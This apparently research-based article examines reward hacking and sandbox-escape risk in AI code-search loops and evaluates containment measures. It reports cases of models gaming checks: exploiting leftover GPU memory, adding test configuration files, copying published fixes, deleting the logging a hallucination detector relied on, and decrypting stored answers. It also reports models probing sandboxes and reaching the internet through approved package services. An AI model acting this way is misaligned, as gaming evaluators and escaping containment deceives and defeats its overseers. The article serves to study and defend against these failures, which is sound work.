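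The GenProg variant deleted a file that the experiment had put within its reach. It did not need to escape, so a stronger sandbox around the whole experiment would have made no difference. To cheat, a candidate program only needs to share something with the evaluator, such as a set of files (as in GenProg), a block of memory, a clock or a whole process.

GenProg also exploited gaps in its tests and flaws in the harness that ran them. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, because the tests checked only that the output was in order. It removed a security flaw from a web server by deleting the affected feature, which none of the five tests covered. With a sixth test, it produced a good repair. The other two cases were harness exploits. A program that always crashed passed its tests because two pieces of testing software encoded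 failures differently. Other programs slept forever, which got around a limit on processor time because a sleeping program uses almost none.

Weak tests can distort a whole field's results. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) compares two evaluations of GenProg. The first counted a bug as repaired if the program passed its tests, and reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. The second also required the repair to be correct and acceptable to a developer, and found only two. The second standard involves some judgement, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

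### The AI CUDA Engineer

A similar mistake appeared in 2025, this time in a graphics processor's memory. On 20 February, the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a search system that writes fast code in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics processors. Programmers call a routine for such a processor a kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages. The system starts with an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library:

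1. A language model rewrites the operation as a function that takes all its data as explicit inputs.
2. A model translates the function into a CUDA routine. The evaluator compares the routine's output with PyTorch's, and a summary of any error goes back to the model for another attempt.
3. An evolutionary search makes the routine faster. Each prompt shows up to five earlier routines that passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and a group of models proposes four new ones.
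4. An archive of successful routines supplies examples for new tasks.

The researchers ran the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch operations. They reported that it matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and speed-ups of at least 50 times for a few routines. They also released more than 17,000 routines as "verified" and suggested that others could train models on them. The announcement quoted in Import AI (2025) gave speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times.

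Programmers outside Sakana soon found that some of its results were false. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code. Another user found that the system had been getting past the correctness check.

Sakana acknowledged this within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news article updated on 24 February, quotes the company's statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit had let routines avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

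Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, explains how reused memory can defeat such a check. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch version to get the right answer, which stays in the graphics processor's memory. If the candidate routine's output occupies the same memory, the right answer will already be there even if the routine does nothing. The evaluator then finds a perfect match and records a very short running time, so a search that rewards correct and fast routines will favour one that computes nothing.

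The "verified" label on the 17,000 routines depended on the flawed check, so training a model on them could have taught it to cheat.

### What Sakana found when it checked again

Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, reported how much loopholes could inflate results on KernelBench. An improved version of the search achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some cheating routines had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

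They then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each routine from several starting states and input settings and estimates running time in more than one way. On this benchmark, the search still found routines up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch's. So the method could produce real improvements, though far smaller than the original announcement had suggested. The announcement's web address now leads to *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana AI's page about the later paper.

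The new system also uses language models to look for errors in a routine before it runs. Separate checkers look for failures to compile, bad memory access and wrong numerical results. Their accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73% respectively, on sets of 30 routines balanced between correct and incorrect, where guessing would score about 50%. The checkers save hardware time, but a search could exploit their mistakes if nothing else checked the result.

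### What evaluators leave within reach

KernelBench and the AI CUDA Engineer exposed leftover outputs. Other evaluators have exposed their clocks, test files, stored answers or scoring code.

Timing code on a graphics processor is difficult because the main program hands over the work and continues without waiting. An evaluator has to wait for the work to finish before it stops the clock. If the clock follows one queue of work while the routine uses another, the clock can stop too early. The Stanford researchers list this among the common forms of reward hacking on KernelBench.

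They recommend comparing each result with what the hardware can physically do. Multiplying two matrices with $N$ rows and $N$ columns takes about $2N^3$ arithmetic operations. The processor must also move three matrices through memory, which comes to $6N^2$ bytes if each number takes two bytes. If the processor can perform $F$ operations and move $B$ bytes per second, the running time can't be shorter than

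$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{2N^3}{F},\ \frac{6N^2}{B}\right)$$

For $N = 4096$ on NVIDIA's H100 processor, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.029 milliseconds. A measured time below 0.138 milliseconds is therefore false, even if the routine passes the correctness check. This test works without identifying how the routine cheated, but it misses any fake result whose measured time stays above the limit.

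When a coding agent can edit a whole project, the most obvious target is the test files. The evaluator for SWE-bench Verified restores the original test files before grading, so editing them has no effect. However, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the evaluator leaves new files in place. The testing software automatically loads certain configuration files, so an agent can add one that changes every test's reported result. The evaluator accepts that report even though the agent controls the environment that produced it.

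Stored answers can be harder to remove. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from public software, so the correct fixes have already been published. According to Wang and colleagues, the model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by reading fixes in the project's version history. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that its agents found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file in one of its hacking tests.

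A candidate program can also interfere with the scoring code, as GenProg did with the crashing program. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. In a side experiment, the researchers used the same process to try to reduce hallucination (false statements by the model). Despite instructions not to, one version removed the logging that the hallucination detector relied on, which let it score well without becoming more truthful. All versions ran in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits, and the researchers found no sign of harmful behaviour towards the host.

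AlphaEvolve met a subtler problem in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. One source of loopholes was a condition that had to hold everywhere but that the evaluator checked only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at every multiple of 0.001. The function

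$$f(x) = -\sin^2(1000\pi x)$$

equals zero at every tested point and is negative everywhere else. It passes the test perfectly and breaks the rule almost everywhere. Another loophole came from using cheap language models as judges, because their verdicts were unreliable.

A sandbox can't stop a function like this, because the program accesses nothing outside its own calculation. A finer grid would catch this one, but another function could fall below zero between the new points. Requiring a proof that the final answer satisfies the condition everywhere would close the loophole.

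### How often it happens

Published rates of reward hacking range from a fraction of a percent to almost three-quarters, partly because researchers have counted different things.

CAISI searched transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Several language models reviewed each transcript and rated their confidence that cheating had occurred, and people checked every apparent success. In their November 2025 summary, Hamin and Edelman call the rates lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, in hacking challenges that require a secret string, every model sometimes tried to guess the string, but none succeeded.

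*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) deliberately made cheating easy by giving three coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder that also contained most of the tests. The agents could copy expected answers into their programs or edit the test files. The instructions were clear for 145 problems, but the other nine were ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

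GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to speed up real software, uses GPT-5 to check each change for signs of cheating. The detector collects several independent verdicts on each change and takes the majority. The benchmark's developers tuned the detector by checking hundreds of its findings by hand.

The study most similar to code search is *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR. Agents repeatedly revised code using feedback from visible tasks, while the researchers also scored the code on tasks the agents couldn't see. They counted reward hacking whenever the visible score improved but the hidden score didn't. The researchers tested three leading models on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm design problems, and on KernelBench.

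| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successful cheating in past evaluation runs | 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and type of cheating |
| Gabor and colleagues, clear problems | Copied answers or altered tests | About 1% (5 of 435 attempts) |
| Gabor and colleagues, ambiguous problems | Copied answers or altered tests | 33% (9 of 27 attempts) |
| GSO | Attempts that the detector judged to be cheating | 30%, including 18% that also passed the correctness tests |
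| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Higher visible score with no hidden improvement | 73.8% on KernelBench, 46.8% on ALE-Bench |

The low CAISI figures come from models that had no search loop selecting their successes. They also include many older models, and the highest rate comes from a hacking benchmark with only 15 tasks, some of which had a loophole that several models found. The workshop study's much higher figures include programs that overfit the visible tasks without cheating. For example, a routine tuned for one input size can fail on another.

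A program that cheats the evaluator without escaping the sandbox is still a failure for whoever runs the search, and the risk grows as the search continues. Between 10 and 100 rounds of optimisation, the share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% to 57.8%. As easy genuine improvements run out, exploiting a flaw in the evaluator may become the quickest way to raise the score. An early check that finds no problems therefore gives little assurance about the final results.

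Wang and colleagues measured how far an evaluator can be fooled. Their tool, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to look for flaws in a benchmark and build a demonstration that scores highly without solving the tasks. The demonstration must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. These demonstrations achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in all, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark.

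BenchJack was instructed to find flaws, and most agents are not, so its results don't mean that agents cheat on nearly every task in ordinary use. But a long search also favors exploiting flaws, and it needs to find only one that affects every task.

### Cheating or good engineering?

Some apparent cheating is arguably good work. Softmax, a common operation in machine learning, turns a list of $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that add up to 1, so the average of its outputs is always $1/n$. KernelBench contained tasks that reduced to a constant in this way. A routine that returns the constant is correct for every input and extremely fast, and a programmer who noticed this would deserve credit. The flaw is in the task, which doesn't measure the ability to write fast code for a graphics processor.

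Large speed-ups can be genuine for a similar reason. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal, only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. Original code that treats this as an ordinary multiplication does thousands of times more arithmetic than necessary when the matrices are large. One of the AI CUDA Engineer's biggest reported improvements was on this operation, where a large speed-up is at least plausible.

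The same action can be cheating in one setting and sensible in another. KernelBench's developers count it as reward hacking when a model calls an existing fast library instead of writing its own routine, though someone who only wants faster software might prefer the library. A programmer who finds that a bug already has a published fix should usually use it, but an agent that does so in a test reveals little about whether it can fix new bugs.

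Unclear instructions also account for some of the highest cheating rates. In one EvilGenie problem, the program must output any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, every pair whose second number is 1 is correct, but the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1, so a program that doesn't cheat has almost no chance of passing. Across the three agents, copied answers and altered tests were about 30 times as common on ambiguous problems as on clear ones, although nine problems is a small sample.

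CAISI judges cheating by whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, even if no written rule forbade it, because it thinks such violations make a measurement less valuable. It avoids the question of whether the model meant to cheat. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating more narrowly, counting only behaviour that goes outside the stated scope or breaks an explicit rule. This definition is fairer to a model with vague instructions, but it could leave out programs whose scores are just as misleading.

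The operator of a code search mainly cares whether the program works. Testing it on fresh inputs can often settle this without judging motives. The softmax shortcut would pass, because it is right for every input. In a GSO case, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced a full check that a list of numbers was consecutive with a check of only three of them. The new version was much faster and passed the tests, but it accepted the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 and returned the wrong data.

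Unclear tasks don't explain other cases. A routine that computes nothing is not an optimisation, and neither is deleting the answer file. In another GSO case, OpenAI's o3 made the tests load a different copy of the software from the one it was meant to improve. The *Darwin Godel Machine* agent was explicitly told to leave the logging alone. Clearer tasks would reduce the problem, but agents also cheated on a few of EvilGenie's clear problems.

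### What stricter evaluators achieved

The largest published before-and-after comparison comes from Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. Cursor designed the tests itself and included one of its own models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a more recent set of real software faults. An AI auditor read each transcript without knowing whether the attempt had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from finding the known solution, most often on the public web and less often in the version history stored with the code.

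Cursor then closed both routes by blocking the internet, except for approved sources of software packages, and removing the version history before the agent started. It restored the history only for scoring. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copied, they covered about 55% of all the tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points on the stricter test. The model could apparently repair many of those faults itself and had copied the answers because it was easier. The audit therefore counts how often the model copied, while the stricter test estimates how much copying raised its score.

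On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under the ordinary rules and by 6.0 under the strict ones, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access that the strict rules removed. A search that compares candidate programs or agents could likewise keep the ones that are best at finding existing answers rather than solving the problems.

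Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own benchmark, built from code that isn't public, as less vulnerable to this problem. But it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which it would have little reason to exaggerate. The more serious doubt is that cheating may not explain the whole difference, because an agent without internet access also loses documentation and other legitimate help. Amazon's tests had already shown that blocking outgoing traffic can change the verdict on unchanged code.

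The comparison also doesn't show that newer models always cheat more. Jain found smaller gaps for OpenAI's GPT models, with no similar increase between versions. Gabor and colleagues tested an earlier generation and found that reward hacking had declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models could be solving the fixed set of problems honestly and cheating on harder ones. Cursor saw more attempts to cheat when it told models to keep working without stopping, which is close to what a code search does.

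Cursor's stricter test may still have let agents look up fixes, because it allowed them to download packages. CAISI had earlier found o3 installing a newer version of a library to read how its developers had fixed the bug. Jain calls the network restriction a best-effort control. OpenAI's agents also got out through a package service, although they had to exploit flaws in it.

Closing known loopholes tends to stop the original exploits but leave the evaluator open to new ones. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark after BenchJack broke it. The original exploits then failed almost completely. But when BenchJack examined the repaired benchmarks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. On the rest, including SWE-bench Verified, it found new ways to score highly.

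The four benchmarks that improved already had strong separation between agent and evaluator, fixed scoring rules and a well-defined format for results. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on none of the tasks in OSWorld and WebArena. BenchJack both found the flaws and judged the repairs, so these results don't rule out cheats it can't find. The other benchmarks had a more basic problem. For example, if an agent and its evaluator run in the same process, repairing the code can't create a boundary between them.

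KernelBench's developers also warn that new exploits appear after they patch the old ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. Version 0.1 added more varied random inputs and fixed tasks whose answers barely changed from one input to another. It also made many tasks much larger, because some had finished so quickly that the time needed to start the routine hid differences in speed. The running time of one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The developers still advise inspecting any high-scoring result by hand.

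Hidden tests help less than one might expect. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem. In three cases, Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a program that didn't solve the problem in general, because both sets came from the same poor selection of inputs. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Language models that read the finished program were better at identifying cheating when the problem was clear.

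Such judges also have limits. GSO's developers found that it can be surprisingly hard to decide what counts as cheating. They required a program to achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up, which removed many cheats without any judgement, but 1% to 5% of attempts were still cheats that succeeded. This threshold works when crude shortcuts produce small gains, but it would not have stopped the fake 50-fold speed-ups on KernelBench.

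In the workshop study, asking an agent to criticise its own work reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse. Hiding the checks appears to help, since the *Darwin Godel Machine* agents tampered with the hallucination detector more often when they could see the checking functions. But a search can still discover a hidden check's weaknesses through the scores the check returns.

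Sealing off stored answers also can't remove what a model learned in training. If its training data included a published repair, the model may reproduce it without internet access. This is less of a risk in a search for a new mathematical construction, because nobody has published the answer. But the evaluator still has memory, files and a clock, and a worthless program can exploit any of these to get a record score.

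## How does running many programs change the risk?

A search gives an unlikely failure many chances to happen. Suppose each program has the same probability $p$ of escaping, and no program affects any other. The chance that one program stays inside the sandbox is $1 - p$, so the chance that all $N$ programs stay inside is $(1 - p)^N$. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

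If each program has a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of escaping, running 10,000 programs gives about a 1% chance of at least one escape. That chance rises to 63% for a million programs, roughly the size of the FunSearch run, and would be 95% for the 3.1 million sandboxes that Amazon started in two weeks. To keep the chance to 1% over a million programs, $p$ has to be about one in 100 million.

$N$ is easy to undercount. It should include every execution that could escape the sandbox, whether or not the evaluator scores it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) puts a search at tens of thousands of model calls, but an agent may run several experiments for each program it submits.

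Programs also differ in how dangerous they are. If program $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the formula becomes

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a model, and find that much of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts. A code search could have the same pattern. Suppose ten programs in a million each have a 10% chance of escaping and the rest have none. The average is still one in a million, and running all million gives a 65% chance of at least one escape. But a test of 1,000 programs picked at random would miss all ten about 99% of the time.

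### Anthropic's incidents as an example

Anthropic's July review found that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If 10,000 further runs each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one such break-in would be about 35%.

The 35% figure is only an illustration, because the six runs were not independent. Four of them came from one scenario and hit the same company. Counting those four as one event halves the rate and lowers the 35% to 19%. Anthropic later reported that the model in that scenario had found accounts in the company's system that other AI instances had probably created. In two of the other incidents, different models used the same route to the internet.

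The rate also comes from a faulty set-up in which somebody had left an internet connection open, so it doesn't measure how often a model would get through a closed one. It depends just as much on which runs are counted. Anthropic later found a seventh run, and seven in the roughly 481 million transcripts it then searched is about 1 in 69 million. That is almost 3,000 times lower than the first figure, but it is no better as a forecast for a code search, because most of those transcripts came from quite different work.

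The model also makes a large difference to $p$. Anthropic gave eight of its models simulated coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. An operator who changes the model therefore can't assume $p$ stays the same.

### How little a clean test proves

An operator might try to measure $p$ by running test programs and counting escapes. Usually there will be none, which leaves open how high $p$ could still be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1 - p)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

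$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small drug studies in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding that such a treatment is harmless. For five trials, the limit is 45%, or 43% by the slightly different method that Marchand and colleagues used. For large $n$, it is close to $3/n$, so supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

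Even that would not be enough for a large search:

| Clean trials | Highest escape rate still plausible | Chance of an escape in a million programs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

The true rate may be far below the limit. But an operator who wants to show statistically that the risk is at most 1% needs about 300 clean trials for every program in the search, and nobody is likely to run that many.

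The trials must also resemble the search. None of the nine models in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench solved a level 4 task, with up to ten attempts each. Ten failures in ten attempts put the 95% upper limit on a model's success rate at 26%. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview, with a much larger token budget, succeeded in 30% of its attempts. The earlier failures were evidence about the earlier models, but the limit did not apply to the new one. A change to the sandbox or the kernel can also make old trials less relevant.

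A trial can also look clean because nobody noticed an escape. If monitoring catches half of all escapes, the operator needs twice as many apparently clean trials to support the same limit. Missed incidents are a practical problem, since Anthropic's first review overlooked one that a later review found.

Jones and colleagues offer a way to learn more from a small test. Instead of recording only whether a prompt produced bad behaviour, they estimate how likely it is to do so, for example by sampling many answers to it. They then take the ten riskiest prompts and extrapolate. If $q(n)$ is the probability for the worst prompt expected among $n$, their method assumes that

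$$-\ln(-\ln q(n)) \approx c + k \ln n$$

where the ten prompts determine $c$ and $k$. When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

The operator of a code search could sample many programs from each prompt and count how often they try to open a forbidden file. Such attempts should be more common than escapes, so a small test might catch some. But the results apply to later prompts only if those resemble the tested ones, and a search rewrites its prompts as it runs.

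Researchers can also tell a capable model to escape, as SandboxEscapeBench does. This deliberately raises $p$, so a sandbox that survives many serious attempts has passed a harder test than one that survives ordinary programs. But the model may attack the wrong part of the sandbox, and if it finds no flaw, we still don't have a number for $p$.

### Selection

All these calculations treat programs as independent, but a code search keeps whatever scores well and uses it to write more. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe how one program that cheats to inflate its score can take over. Their search system, Vesper, draws 70% of the parents for new programs from the top fifth by score. Each island, or subpopulation, holds at most five programs, so the top fifth of a full island is a single program. If that program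 is a cheat, it would be the parent of about 70% of the new programs written there. Vesper also copies top programs to neighbouring islands.

Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii. No radius can exceed 0.5, so the sum can't exceed 13. With a strong model and no check for cheating, the search recorded scores above 10 billion.

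Ishibashi and colleagues warn that such cheats can make the rest of a search "effectively meaningless". But in their own experiment, after they discarded every score above 3, the best packing from the unchecked searches was as good as the best from the checked ones. At least on this problem, selection multiplied the cheats but didn't stop the searches from finding good packings.

The effect of running many programs on the risk of escape to the host depends on whether escaping raises a program's score. If it does, selection turns one escape into many. If an attempted escape crashes the program, its score falls and the search drops it, which lowers the risk of a repeat.

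Selection can also make the first escape much more likely when one of the steps towards it raises a program's score. Suppose an escape needs two changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a new program. If the programs are written independently, each has a one-in-a-million chance of containing both changes, so running 10,000 gives a 1% risk of escape. But if the first change alone raises the score, the search will find and keep it after about 1,000 programs. If every later program builds on that one, the second change should take about another 1,000, and an escape within 10,000 programs is almost certain.

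### Learning from earlier programs

A language model can also learn a trick from the programs in its prompt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this with programming problems that each had a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade the cheat needed to pass it. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single value of $p$ therefore can't describe a search in which one success can change the rate that much.

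Rejecting the cheat was not enough to stop agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A database that marks a cheat as rejected but keeps showing it to the model may therefore spread it. Removing the cheat from later prompts looks safer. Among fresh agents that received only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, close to the 32% among agents whose predecessor had seen an empty record.

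Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By Carter and Woolson's formula, this is compatible with a cheating rate of up to 3.5%. The result shows a large difference between models but doesn't guarantee good behaviour over a long search.

Vesper provides weaker evidence of the same effect in an actual code search. With the stronger model and cheat detection on, 16.6% of programs were cheats when agents could read the history of earlier attempts, compared with 7.8% when they couldn't. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version only twice, so the difference could be due to chance.

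Vaid studied cheating on tests. Sandbox escapes may not spread as easily, because copying an escape can take more skill, but the agents at OpenAI did pass routes to the internet to one another. Reinforcement learning can raise $p$ even if no information passes between programs, because training changes the model, as it did in the OpenAI training run where probing became more common.

Until a program first finds a flaw in the sandbox, building on earlier programs can lower the risk. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, about 30% of the lines that searches add are exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. A million programs that repeat this much code try fewer different things than a million independent programs would, so they are less likely to find an unknown flaw. The repetition also means that deleted code can come back later in a search.

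### One flaw for every program

Programs in a search normally run in copies of the same sandbox, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sandbox has a certain flaw and, if it does, each program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping through it. The average chance of escape is then one in a million per program. Over a million programs, the chance of at least one escape is about 0.1%, which is the chance that the flaw exists. It would be about 63% if the escapes were independent. If the flaw does exist, about 1,000 programs will escape.

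A flaw shared by every sandbox makes an escape less likely than independent failures at the same average rate would, but many more sandboxes can fail at once. It also means 150 identical evaluators provide no more protection than one. A shared flaw matters most to an operator who can tolerate one escape but not a thousand, for example because each sandbox holds a different customer's data.

Using one model for every run creates a similar link, because separate runs may arrive at the same trick. The Decoder reports that 18 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on one test independently tried to find and decrypt the test's stored answers, and two succeeded. The rate was 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% for a single agent. Three or four independent agents per run would produce about the same increase, so it doesn't show that the agents encouraged one another. Anthropic did not count this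 as a security problem, because nobody had restricted where the model could search.

A flaw in a shared evaluator can at least be fixed once for all later programs. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. One program lost the code that limited how much it kept, so it discarded nothing. The model's answers did not suffer, and the program got an artificially high score. The researchers then made the evaluator reject any program that kept the wrong amount, which blocked the same cheat in every later program. False scores already in a database remain until somebody reruns those programs through the corrected evaluator.

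### Searches with a much lower risk

The one-in-a-million value of $p$, the probability that a program escapes, is an illustration and has not been measured for any code search. Escaping would not raise the score of a program that computes a short mathematical function if the evaluator scores only its answer and the sandbox contains no answers to copy. If the model writing the programs also lacks the skill to attack a sandbox, $p$ could be so small that running a million programs adds little risk.

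Model ability clearly affected cheating in Vesper. The weaker model produced no detected cheats in roughly 380 programs, so the 95% upper limit on its cheating rate is about 0.8%, far below the stronger model's rates. The detector also used the weaker model, so it might have missed subtle cheats. But even with the detector off, the weaker model's best scores were believable, whereas the stronger model's best score was an implausible 10 billion.

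Restricting what the model may change also helps limit reward hacking. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, found that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when models could rewrite whole files than when they could make only limited edits.

An operator can also run fewer programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found that independent sampling, where no program builds on another, can often match evolutionary search with far fewer tokens. Independent sampling removes the effects of selection and copying, but not the effect of a shared flaw. In Vesper, an agent spends more time on each program. Vesper beat an ordinary evolutionary search using 452 programs instead of 1,671, but its agents ran commands and edited files during the search. Cutting $N$ to about a quarter lowers the risk only if $p$ rises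 less than fourfold, and agents with larger token budgets are better at escaping.

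## What containment does a code search loop need?

Published accounts of code search systems describe the search in detail but hardly describe the sandbox. Google DeepMind's public FunSearch code has a stub for the sandbox, which stops with an error until the user writes one. The notes with the code list the sandbox among the parts left out, so the stub isn't evidence that FunSearch ran unprotected. The FunSearch paper mentions limits on time and memory, and the AlphaEvolve paper describes a cluster that scores programs in parallel, but neither gives enough detail about files, network access or the kernel for an operator to rebuild the isolation.

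The open-source systems leave more of the containment to the user. In its 2025 releases, OpenEvolve saved each candidate program to a temporary file and called the user's scoring function on it under a time limit, so the program had only the isolation that this function supplied. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve could run each evaluation as a local process or send it to a computing cluster, optionally in a container. A separate process protects the search from a crash, but the program in it can still read whatever the user can.

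NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents also run command-line tools, by default, with all the permissions of the person who started them. NVIDIA considers the main threat to be prompt injection through files the agent reads. A search loop that works on public software faces that threat too, and its own programs may also misbehave because doing so raises their score.

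### Official advice

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) proposed rules for AI sandboxes to protect against information leaks, manipulation of people and cyberattacks from inside the sandbox. At the time, language models could not yet write useful programs. AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, released in 2025, addresses similar concerns in software. It handles the model's tools, the host and the network separately, so an evaluation can combine a strong host boundary with a loose network rule, or the reverse. Only the model's commands run inside the sandbox, not the model itself.

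The interim advice that the NCSC published in August 2026 also treats these questions separately. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists its four levels of network restriction:

1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
2. It can contact only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can contact only the service that runs the model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

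Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a similar scale for computing, from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one with dedicated hardware. For especially risky work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance.

A code search can often meet the fourth network level by cutting off its candidate programs from the network while the model stays outside the sandbox. Few operators can run a frontier model inside one. In FunSearch, the model writes a function and a different machine runs it, so the second machine needs no connection to the model. The same arrangement works for an agent if its commands go into the sandbox one at a time and only their output comes back. The NCSC similarly recommends separating the agent's execution from supporting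 systems and from the service that runs the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Heaton recommends the second level, a list of approved destinations, to stop an agent from leaking what it reads. Such a list helps, but agents used OpenAI's package service, an approved destination, to reach the internet. Each service on the list therefore needs its own review of what it can contact, whether one program can leave data there for another, and who would notice if that happened.

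Anthropic wrote stricter rules in August for outside organisations that test its unreleased models on hacking tasks, and it follows them itself. By default, the sandbox can contact only the model's API, and the access keys are kept outside the sandbox. Testers must check this configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the run live. The company admitted that its earlier evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

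Two of these rules need adapting for code search. Nobody can confirm in advance that an open mathematical problem has a better answer than the known one. An operator can instead give credit for partial progress and end the search after a fixed number of rounds without a genuine improvement. This keeps an agent from spending a huge budget on a task where it has no legitimate way to make progress.

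Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas the description would be false, as it was for Mythos 5. Such an instruction is easy to include, but the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone. Turner reports that critical instructions may need repeating, because an agent that works for days may lose them when the software shortens its record of earlier steps.

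### OpenAI's revised design

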